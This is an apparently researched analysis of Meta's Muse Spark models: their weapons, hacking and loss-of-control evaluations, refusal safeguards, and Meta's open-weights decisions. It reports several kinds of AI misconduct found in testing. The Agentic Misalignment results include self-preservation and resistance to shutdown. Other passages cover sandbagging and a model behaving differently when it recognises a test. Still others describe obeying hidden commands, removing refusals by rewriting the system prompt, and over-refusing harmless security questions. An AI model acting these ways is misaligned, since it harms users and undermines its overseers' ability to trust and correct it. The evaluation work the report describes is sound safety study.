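Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the model was probably "high" risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. It rated the risks of hacking and loss of control moderate or lower even without safeguards. Wang later cited the biology finding when explaining why Muse Spark was closed. The finding is a good reason for caution, but Meta did not test what people could do with the weights if it released them.

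Meta tested three versions of Muse Spark: the model alone, without a product's filters and hidden instructions; a "helpful-only" version, made without the usual training to refuse; and Meta AI, the complete system people use in the app. Meta reported biology refusal scores only for Meta AI, and results for Meta AI do not show how the bare weights would behave.

Meta's safety and security teams led the testing, with outside help. The biosecurity group SecureBio supplied several of the biology tests, the consultancy Faculty helped design others, and the security firm Irregular ran its own hacking tests. After a preliminary assessment, Meta also tried early versions on a small share of its users before the launch, with the biology safeguards switched on.

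### Biological and chemical weapons

Some of the tests measured knowledge that both scientists and attackers could use. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in a virus laboratory, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the human experts. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.9%. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released for download a year earlier, scored 26.1%.

High scores on such tests do not prove that a model could help with an attack. Meta and Faculty therefore wrote 44 tasks based on the obstacles that usually stop attackers: 15 on chemical weapons, 16 on biological weapons and 13 on planning and logistics. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%.

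The helpful-only Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 planning tasks. A separate group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that the model could make an attack easier.

These numbers are rough. The experts could not agree on which mistakes would ruin an attempt, so Meta did not count such mistakes in the published scores, and an answer with a fatal error could still score well. But the model had no internet access or other tools during the tests, so a real user might get more help from it.

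In most places Meta writes that it could not rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to an attack, but in its account of the decision it writes that the model had demonstrated the ability to do so. The first wording fits the evidence better, because the high rating was a precaution and Meta had not shown that a novice could build a weapon with Muse Spark.

Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help well-funded experts create new biological weapons, because it considered this less relevant to a chat app without an API. It would have to complete that assessment before a riskier kind of release.

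The same tasks provide the best argument against keeping the model closed. Meta also ran them on three unnamed open-weight models. The strongest, "OSS Model A", reached the lower mark on 8 of the 15 chemical tasks, 9 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 planning tasks. Someone looking for this kind of help could therefore already download a model about as useful as Muse Spark.

That comparison deserves only limited weight, for two reasons. OSS Model A also graded all the answers, including its own, and may have scored its own too generously. And under Meta's rules, the existence of another company's dangerous model does not remove any outcome from the list of threats.

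### Hacking

Muse Spark was weaker at hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, it succeeded on 65.4% of single attempts, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. With ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 79%, and on a larger set of 198 challenges, it solved 86.4%. Meta's rules call for harder tests once a model reaches 75% in any category with ten attempts, so these scores alone were not enough to justify a moderate rating.

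Irregular gave Muse Spark 27 tasks that each required one kind of hacking skill, and the model solved 19 of them at least once in 20 runs. Irregular then set it ten complete attacks, in which it had to break into one machine and work its way through a network to a final target. It completed none of them. It often started competently but could not get from one machine to the next.

On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software, Muse Spark succeeded 43.5% of the time. Anthropic reported a score of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 72.2% when Meta ran it with Meta's own software. Meta's engineers found that Muse Spark mostly read the code and guessed at an input that would crash the program, while Claude built the program and ran it to find out why a guess had failed.

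The evidence on fraud was less reassuring. In 852 simulated scams, a model had to persuade a sceptical victim to take a step such as clicking a link. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, higher than all four open-weight models in the comparison. The best of those, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 54.0. Meta described Muse Spark's result as roughly within the range of comparable models and saw no sudden jump in ability. That is fair, since the lead is small, and Meta's consultants thought persuasion was not the main limit on scammers.

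### Safeguards in the model and around it

Meta relied mainly on refusals to reduce the biological and chemical risk. This table shows the share of dangerous requests that each model or system refused.

| Subject of the requests | Number | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (BioTIER) | 501 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% | 13.3% | 21.2% |
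| Virology | 63 | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Human pathogens | 87 | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical weapons | Not stated | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 66.1% | 86.6% |

Meta AI refused all but about ten of the 501 BioTIER requests. But the table's comparison favors Meta, because it sets Meta's complete system against rival models that Meta accessed through an API, without any extra protection their makers add in their own apps. Some rivals may also have scored low in virology because their makers chose to let them answer questions that legitimate researchers ask.

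Meta then repeated the BioTIER requests with five standard tricks, such as putting the request into a poem or surrounding it with harmless encyclopaedia text. Meta AI still refused at least 92.6% of requests, above the 40% that Meta's rules give as an example of an acceptable minimum. Claude refused slightly more, 94.4%, against the trick that worked best on Meta AI, although Meta wrote that its system matched or beat every model tested. All five tricks were fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would change tactics after each refusal. Meta had not yet added such attacks to its biology tests.

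Only part of this protection would remain if Meta released the weights. Developers would still get the model's trained refusals, which are in the weights. The rest runs on Meta's servers: the hidden instructions that Meta AI receives before each conversation, filters against misuse, systems that detect and deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Meta did not publish the full list of protections, to avoid helping attackers.

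Most of the protection against hacking requests was in the model itself. Attackers who tried to trick the bare model into helping with cyberattacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, and the complete system lowered that only to 8.2%. The outer layer also increased wrongful refusals. The bare model refused 11.0% of harmless questions about computer security, while Meta AI refused 30.3% in its quick mode and 17.6% in its slower one.

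Meta gave no such pair of numbers for biology, where the risk was highest, so outsiders could not tell how often the bare model refused BioTIER requests. A rate of 95%, for example, would give an open version a strong starting point, while 60% would mean that the filters accounted for many of the refusals.

The bare model's results in other attacks were mixed. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

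| Attack | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Requests for forbidden content, over a long conversation with an attacker that adapts | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Harmful tasks for an AI agent | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Commands hidden in material the model reads | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

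The second row shows how much an adaptive attacker can achieve, though it covers forbidden content in general, not just weapons. Meta considered the last two rows less urgent because Meta AI did not yet let users connect the model to outside tools, but developers who download a model can connect it to any tools they like.

Meta can also repair a closed system. An outside team of human testers found a few ways around the safeguards, and Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI before the launch. It could not make such fixes to downloaded copies of an open model.

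People with the weights can also remove the refusals, for example by rewriting the instructions the model receives before a conversation. Meta's testers did this for the weapons tasks because even the helpful-only version sometimes refused. They gave every model a new "safety policy" that ruled out refusing, which reduced refusals enough for the tests to go ahead. This does not show that the method would work as well on the ordinary Muse Spark, but anyone running the model on their own computer could try it.

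The other way is fine-tuning, which Meta left out of its tests.

### Loss of control and awareness of tests

To assess the risk of losing control of Muse Spark, Meta looked for signs that the model could undermine its tests or monitoring. Meta found that the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task. It also found too little evidence of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to be concerned.

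Two benchmarks of harmful behaviour gave different impressions. One was PropensityBench, built by researchers at the University of Maryland, the data company Scale AI and other institutions. It gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools, adds pressure such as limited resources, and records whether the model uses the tools. Its 5,874 scenarios cover hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. In one kind of scenario, the model can override an industrial safety warning.

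Meta's scientists ran the benchmark before the launch and found Muse Spark less inclined to take harmful actions than the leading models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. The result is encouraging but hard to assess because the university gave no scores. It also did not name the other models. The university had a reason to publicise its own work, and Wang founded Scale, which Meta half owns.

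Muse Spark did worse on the other benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, where it came just under Meta's limit for harmful actions by AI agents. The behaviour included self-preservation and resistance to shutdown. Both results may be accurate, because a model can avoid dangerous tools when short of resources and still behave badly when someone threatens to replace it.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognised it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is.

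Meta checked how often Muse Spark mentioned suspecting that it was being tested. The model did so in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. A likely reason is that public tests, or discussions of them, were in the training data. Meta then looked at 20 evaluations to see whether this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and found evidence that it did in three. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to launch, and most used publicly available material.

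This follow-up is useful, but counting what a model writes can miss any suspicion it leaves unwritten. Meta conceded that a sophisticated enough model could make a whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

The uncertainty matters more for the hacking rating than for the biology rating. Meta had already rated Muse Spark's biology risk high, and the true risk would be higher still if the model had hidden some of its knowledge. In hacking, Meta was reassured by the model's poor results, so sandbagging could have made that rating too low. This is less likely because the model almost never mentioned being tested during Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities.

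### Wang's explanation

Meta gave no safety reason for withholding the weights when it launched Muse Spark. Wang discussed the model on the Core Memory podcast in May, but his most direct published comments on the subject were to Bloomberg, about high-risk areas early in training. He said that besides biology, "a number of risks were elevated".

Telecomlive reproduced the quotation but summarised Wang's position more strongly. It reported that Meta kept the model proprietary because tests had flagged risks that the company could not safely contain in an open release, and that Wang said rival labs were running into the same problem. In the quotation itself, Wang describes the risks but does not link them to the release decision.

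Wang's remark about biology matches Meta's published results. His remark about other risks fits less well, since Meta rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower before safeguards. But he was talking about early training, and most of the published tests used the finished model.

Keeping Muse Spark closed after a "high risk" finding is reasonable under Meta's rules, because the final rating relied partly on filters and monitoring that would not be released with the weights.

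Meta never published the experiment that would have settled whether releasing Muse Spark's weights would add to the weapons risk from existing open-weight models. It could have fine-tuned Muse Spark to remove its refusals, then compared how much the result helped with weapons against the best of those models. By leaving fine-tuning out of its final tests, Meta took the closed release as given. Early biology results may have led Meta to keep the model closed, as Wang's account suggests, but the published tests don't confirm this.

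Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 3 June 2026, gave the mode that uses several agents at once the same ratings as the ordinary model. It again left out malicious fine-tuning and put little weight on abilities that people could use only through an API or with the weights. The safeguards held up slightly less well in this mode. BioTIER refusals fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, and the score on MASK, the honesty test, fell from 89.1% to 82.5%.

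### The commercial explanation

Meta also had business reasons to keep the model closed. Fortune explained in 2025 that companies that open a powerful model let rivals copy it, adapt it or sell the same thing for less. The Next Web took the closed launch as a sign that Meta thought it could no longer risk falling further behind.

Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta did not depend on selling access to models, but this argument became weaker once the company planned to offer Muse Spark to developers through an API. Wang said in April that the API was "coming soon". Meta then postponed it several times, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Techeconomy, though a spokesperson replied that early partners were already testing it.

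The timing also favours the commercial explanation. If the unnamed sources behind the 2025 reports were right, Meta was discussing a closed model in July of that year, when the new lab had barely begun work, and by December it wanted one it could charge for, though it did not yet have a finished model to test.

Biological risk also cannot explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark's size and architecture, because those details could help a competitor but not someone trying to make a weapon.

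Wang's explanation may still have been sincere. The biology tests were extensive and involved outside specialists, and given the results, publishing the weights without first testing what fine-tuning could do would have been reckless. Safety was a sufficient reason to keep the April model closed, but probably not the only one. Meta might well have made the same choice if the biology scores had been low.

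The safety and commercial explanations lead to different expectations about later releases. If safety was decisive, Meta should have opened a model once it had dealt with the dangerous knowledge, even if that model was its best, whereas a company guarding its competitive position should have waited until it had a better one to keep for itself. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. This fits the commercial explanation, but safety could also explain it, because a stronger model may be more dangerous.

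## Muse Image, Muse Video and paid developer access, July 2026

Meta released two more closed products in July. It launched an image generator on the 7th, and on the 9th it began selling outside developers access to a new version of Muse Spark. Selling access gave the company a stronger commercial reason to keep its weights private.

### Muse Image, Muse Video and the name Mango

Muse Image and Muse Video were MSL's first models for generating images and video. Muse Image launched in the Meta AI app, on meta.ai, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and in WhatsApp in some countries, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026). Meta only previewed Muse Video, describing it as "coming soon".

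Meta's post does not mention Mango, but press reports link the name to the Muse models. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Mango was the original codename of Muse Image. In November, 凤凰网's *Meta弃用“牛油果”“芒果”等AI模型水果代号* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, gave Mango as the shared codename of the image and video models. It added that Zuckerberg and Wang had confirmed some of the fruit names on a podcast, without specifying which. The evidence is good but second-hand, and slightly stronger for Muse Image than for Muse Video. Meta built both models on the same pretraining, which would also fit a shared codename.

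Business Insider's sources said that Meta had since stopped naming models after fruit, because the names no longer suited a company building frontier AI. Wang joked that the only fruit bigger than a watermelon might be a durian. (Watermelon was the codename of the Muse Wonder models.)

### How Muse Image makes a picture

Muse Image first plans the image, then searches the web or writes code if the task calls for it, and then generates a draft. It can check and revise the draft before the user sees it. Meta contrasts Muse Image with generators that turn a prompt directly into a picture.

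In one of Meta's examples, a user wants a comic-style poster with a scannable QR code. The model writes code to generate the QR code, opens the file to check it, and composes the scene around it. For an infographic about the origin of the Moon, it first looks up the science and existing diagrams. In a third example, it drafts a magazine page that should contain the formula n(n + 1)/2, finds that the division sign is missing, and corrects the error.

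Meta says it did not design the model to revise its own images. The model learned to do so during reinforcement learning, because revising produced better images, which earned higher rewards. Depending on the fault, it may edit a detail, start again or switch to a tool.

Meta also tested two ways of using more computing power to make a picture. Generating several images and keeping the best helped at first, but the gains soon stopped. Letting the model reason for longer, use more tools and make more revisions worked better, and each doubling of computing power raised people's ratings by about the same number of points. These results come from Meta's internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without the model.

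Muse Image can also work with Muse Spark. For instance, they can build a small game together, with Muse Spark writing the code and Muse Image drawing the characters. In another example, Muse Image shows a user's bedroom furnished with items for sale nearby on Facebook Marketplace. As with Muse Spark, Meta would not release the weights for these tools.

### Independent rankings

Muse Image ranked second on Arena, formerly LMArena, for making images from text, for editing a single image and for combining several images. Muse Video ranked third for making video from text. Meta recorded these rankings on 5 July, two days before the launch. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was ahead of Muse Image, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 were ahead of Muse Video, according to 量子位's *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026).

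This was a better debut than Muse Spark's, at least relative to the competition. But Arena's voters choose the picture they prefer, and an attractive diagram can still be wrong, so the rankings do not test Meta's claims about accuracy. Meta acknowledged that Muse Video had trouble matching sound to pictures and showing fast motion realistically.

### The dispute over Instagram photos

Muse Image immediately drew criticism for a feature that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by tagging the account in a prompt. Meta turned the feature on by default. People who objected had to opt out in their settings, and Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

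The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to obtain clear, documented consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. This did not address the main complaint, that the feature used people's faces without asking, even in harmless pictures.

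Wang told Axios that Meta was "being thoughtful" about what to do next. On 10 July, three days after the launch, Meta withdrew the feature and conceded it had "missed the mark", as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta said it had meant to let people control whether others could use their public content. But people can hardly exercise that control if they don't know the feature exists. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the withdrawal.

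### No open version of the media models

As of December 2026, Meta appears not to have released the weights of Muse Image or Muse Video, or promised to. The launch post does not mention weights or a licence. In August, Meta made a specific promise about Muse Spark 1.2, a language model, according to Fortune (2026). Meta later offered Muse Image on its developer site through its paid API. The April report had not named Mango, so Meta did not break a promise by keeping it closed.

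Meta has given no public reason. A commercial motive is easy to see, because Muse Image is free to use but Meta sells subscriptions with higher limits, and it planned to offer the model to advertisers within weeks of launch.

There is also a reasonable safety case for withholding the weights. Meta could switch off the Instagram feature in a day, but it could not stop people from running a downloaded image model on photos of anyone they liked. Meta also puts an invisible watermark, Content Seal, in images made in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai so that others can check their origin. Someone with the weights could probably leave it out. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework would not settle whether to release them, because it deals with catastrophes such as biological attacks and not with fake pictures of real people.

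### What changed in Muse Spark 1.1

On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes as a model for "agentic tasks", meaning jobs it carries out in many steps with little supervision. Meta reported that the model improved most at using tools and computers, understanding images and other media, and programming, which had been a weakness of the original.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta trained the model to divide a job among several subagents working in parallel. When it works under another agent, it hands back any decision that exceeds its permissions. It can take in about a million tokens at once, and on long jobs it condenses earlier exchanges while keeping what later steps will need. When operating a computer, it writes a script or clicks through the screen, whichever is faster or simpler.

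Meta said the model beat Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning and surpassed older OpenAI and Anthropic models in some areas. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) notes that Meta did not compare the model with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that it trailed them on one coding leaderboard.

Independent tests placed Muse Spark 1.1 just below the top models. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and two points behind Claude Sonnet 5. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April, when the index had ten tests instead of nine, so the one-point difference is not evidence of a decline. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked sixth in Arena's blind comparisons of text answers.

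Its best result was on MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools over several steps, where it came first with 88.1%. Scale AI runs that leaderboard, and Meta owns 49% of Scale, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

### The Meta Model API

Developers could now build on the model through the new Meta Model API. According to Quartz (2026), this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. Meta first opened the API as a public preview only in the United States, and later extended it to more countries. New accounts received $20 in credit. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) called the service "self-serve", but Quartz reported a waiting list. Meta did not let outside platforms such as OpenRouter resell the model.

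Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. A million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 from Claude Fable 5. Customers also pay for the tokens a reasoning model produces while thinking, so a model with low token prices can be expensive to use if it thinks at length. Meta's model was still cheap per task. Artificial Analysis calculated a cost of $0.26 per task on its index, and among models that scored at least as well, only GPT-5.6 Luna cost less, at $0.21.

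Meta also made it easy to switch, since programs written for OpenAI's API needed only a new address, key and model name. The same compatibility makes it easy for customers to leave, so Meta would have to keep competing on price and quality.

### The safety rating for a model others could build on

In the Meta AI app, Meta writes the hidden instructions and decides which tools the model can use, but API customers do both themselves. Meta therefore based its safety assessment of Muse Spark 1.1 on the API and treated the result as an upper limit on the added risk from its own apps.

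Meta again rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower". The main change was in hacking, where Meta could no longer rule out a "high" risk before safeguards. The table shows some of the scores behind the assessment.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges solved on a single attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
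| CyberGym | Finding flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench | Attacks with several stages | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| AgentDojo | Obeying commands hidden in material the model reads (lower is better) | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions by AI agents (lower is better) | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

On Cybench, Muse Spark 1.1 exceeded Meta's 75% threshold for harder tests even with one attempt at each challenge instead of ten. But it almost always failed at longer attacks, which GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter of the time. The "high" rating therefore looks like a precaution, as the original model's biology rating was.

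The model's behaviour as an agent improved greatly, at least on these tests. The last row warrants some caution because Muse Spark 1.1 also scored 55.1 on a test of situational awareness, up from 29.3, and a model that is better at working out its circumstances may also be better at recognising when it is being tested.

Meta tested the model's resistance to hidden commands without outside filters, so the resistance came from the model itself and would carry over to an open release, at least until someone fine-tuned the model. But for biology and hacking, Meta still relied partly on monitoring users, so the rating would not have justified releasing the weights.

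Meta advised developers to add their own safeguards, restrict which tools the model could use, and isolate it from other systems. Meta's customers thus took on some of the responsibility for safety even while the model remained closed.

### What selling access changes

In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama cost Meta little. That argument was harder to apply to Muse Spark 1.1, because Meta was selling access to the model, and anyone who could download it could have sold access too. Zuckerberg connected the paid service with closed weights when he told Bloomberg, in a passage Siegler quotes, that this was the first "real serious API" Meta had offered, "since this is not an open source model".

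Meta might lose little when customers move to another host. Peers, writing for The Information, thought Meta intended to spend a fortune subsidising the service to take market share from its rivals. If Meta loses money on every request, it saves money in the short run when a customer leaves. Zuckerberg's old argument is weaker than it was but still has some force, because advertising still pays for the company's AI.

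Later prices cast some doubt on the idea of a large subsidy. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five other companies selling access to Muse Spark Open at $1.25 and $4.25 on 16 October, the day after Meta released the model's weights. Meta had charged the same prices for Muse Spark 1.1. Those companies have no advertising business like Meta's to fund losses, so the price may well cover the cost of running the model, though they did not have to pay for training it. One day's prices are weak evidence, and some may have been introductory offers, but they show that releasing the weights did not immediately force the price down.

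Meta may value its customers' data more than their money. In September it began offering a much lower price, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, to customers who let it train on their data, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). A company that sends the model 800 million tokens a month and gets back 100 million would pay $1,425 at the normal price and $100 if it consented, so Meta would give up $1,325 a month for the data. If the company ran a downloaded model instead, Meta would get neither the money nor the data. This gives Meta a reason to keep customers on its own servers even if it earns little from them, and it fits the theory of feedback loops that Wang put forward at CSIS.

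When Meta was still promoting Llama, Zuckerberg said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* that developers wanted open models partly because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could change their APIs at will. Developers who built on Muse Spark 1.1 ran the same risk with Meta. Wang said at the launch that an open version was in development, but gave no date.

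## Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's case for open weights, August and September 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a language model with about 30 billion parameters that runs on a good home computer. It was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier. Meta also promised to open "a version of" the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This was a firmer commitment than any Meta had made in April, because Meta now named a model and gave a rough date. The weights came out on 15 October, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

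### A model for agents on a home computer

Meta built Glimmer for local agents, programs that carry out long tasks on the user's own machine. Meta said an agent that manages someone's schedule, drafts their replies and organises their files needs deep access to their personal information. If the model runs locally, the user doesn't have to send that information to a company.

Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, training it on the larger model's outputs. Unlike Llama 4 Maverick, Glimmer uses all of its parameters for every token, so it needs much less memory than Maverick but more computation per token.

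At full precision the weights take up about 60 gigabytes. In its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta also offers two compressed versions, one of 16.8 gigabytes for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory and one of 19.7 gigabytes for cards with 32. Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% for the smaller file and 0.2% for the larger across 15 benchmarks.

Meta also supplied a small second model, called a drafter, to speed Glimmer up. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through all the weights. The drafter predicts a block of 16 tokens, and Glimmer checks the block in a single pass, keeping the correct predictions and correcting the wrong ones. This raised the speed from 75 to 233 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and from 24 to 38 on an Apple M4 Max.

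Muse Glimmer's licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on the number of users, no list of forbidden uses and no exclusion for the EU. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The licence removes the Open Source Initiative's main objection to Llama.

Glimmer still isn't open source by the OSI's definition. A copy of the model card posted by the start-up Unsloth lists weights among the released files, but no training code or data. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the size of the training data and how Meta collected it as "undisclosed". Most open-weight developers disclose no more than Meta does. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored the model 44 on the firm's openness index, the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash and higher than most open models.

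### How good Glimmer is

The table compares Glimmer with two open-weight models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The Intelligence Index scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the rest come from Meta's model card.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 35 | 30 | 38 |
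| MCP Atlas | Using software tools over several steps | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing real software | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Working from a command line | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional tasks (a rating) | 953 | 811 | 1141 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
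| Siren AgentDojo | Obeying commands hidden in material the model reads (lower is better) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
| CI Memories | Passing on personal information inappropriately (lower is better) | 26.4 | 12.1 | 53.4 |

SiliconANGLE noted that Glimmer beat both rivals on half of Meta's two dozen benchmarks. It beat Gemma on 19 of the two dozen, so Meta could fairly present it as the better of the two American models. Qwen scored slightly higher on the independent index with fewer parameters. In April Wang had wanted developers to have an American open model. Glimmer gave them a good small one, but it did not clearly beat its Chinese rival.

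Artificial Analysis found that when Glimmer failed to answer a factual question correctly, it had guessed 82% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 49% for Qwen. Attackers who hid commands in the material Glimmer read succeeded in more than a quarter of attempts, a serious problem for a program that opens its owner's email. Meta recommends that developers add their own protections, such as asking the user to confirm any action that can't be undone.

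### The risk ratings

Meta's preparedness team assessed Glimmer "as a matter of prudence" and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control. Meta's safety framework did not require the assessment, because Glimmer was generally less capable than Muse Spark and so did not count as Frontier AI.

Meta tested Glimmer only for the chemistry and biology rating. It inferred the other two from the original Muse Spark, which had the same ratings and was broadly stronger. Verdict reported Meta's broader statement that it had assessed the model for open release "across all relevant categories".

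The inference is reasonable but limited, because Muse Spark's tests left out malicious fine-tuning and so could not show what someone might make of a weaker model by retraining it. Retraining Glimmer takes little hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts the minimum at one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory for light fine-tuning, and eight for full fine-tuning. Glimmer's model card describes Meta's safety training but reports no test of whether that training survives fine-tuning.

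Glimmer scored 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, between Qwen's 33.7% and Gemma's 43.5%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a much larger open model, scored 48.0% and also beat Glimmer on the other five science tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats".

Meta measured new risk against other companies' models that anyone could already download. The April report had not specified a baseline. The result would have looked worse against Meta's own last open release, Llama 4 Maverick, which had scored only 26.1% on the virology test. Meta's choice of baseline is sensible for a small model that trails bigger ones, but it would not help assess a model that led the field.

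### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg gave his reasons the same day in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He had published a shorter version in the Wall Street Journal in July, which the Washington Examiner summarised in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. The essay bases its argument on individual empowerment, invention and a balance of power.

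Zuckerberg uses "empowerment" to mean that people should decide for themselves what AI does for them. People disagree about what makes a good life, and he thinks no expert or machine can settle the question for everyone. He therefore argues that an AI agent should pursue its user's goals, not its maker's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

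Zuckerberg's point about invention is mostly about jobs. He argues that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things AI might invent for them. He also argues that computing power will always be scarce, so using it to automate existing work leaves less for other uses. If inventing new things is worth more than automating existing work, he expects AI to create jobs faster than it removes them.

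Zuckerberg also bases his safety argument on people's disagreements. He argues that a single benevolent superintelligence is impossible because no single AI could serve everyone's conflicting values. In his view, a dominant AI would favour some people over others, whoever controlled it. He wants many AI systems with different owners and goals, each limiting what the others can do, as competing institutions do in a democracy. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

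He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair security flaws.

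### Attackers would have it too

The analogy with lawyers depends on a court having a judge, rules and an opponent. Someone who releases a virus faces no opponent at that moment. The victims' AI can help them develop a vaccine, but only after people have begun to fall ill, and millions of well-meaning users don't offset the harm done by one malicious user. If the attacker used an open-weight model, its developer can't revoke access to it.

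Casey Newton pressed this point in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objecting that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but the objection is still a good one.

Zuckerberg replies that free societies already let people own things that can do harm, and stay safe by making sure that the police and the military have more resources than criminals. He argues that defenders will have more computing power, so they will get more out of the same models and sometimes have better ones.

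This argument is most convincing for hacking. A company can run a model over its own software before an attacker does, and a repair closes the hole permanently once people install it. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, which relied on open models during a security incident. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, and until they do, a widely available hacking tool may help attackers more than defenders. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He proposes that labs give the government copies of models still in training, along with engineers, so that it can protect critical systems before public release.

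Zuckerberg has much less to offer on biology. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy", but that would come too late for a model people had already downloaded.

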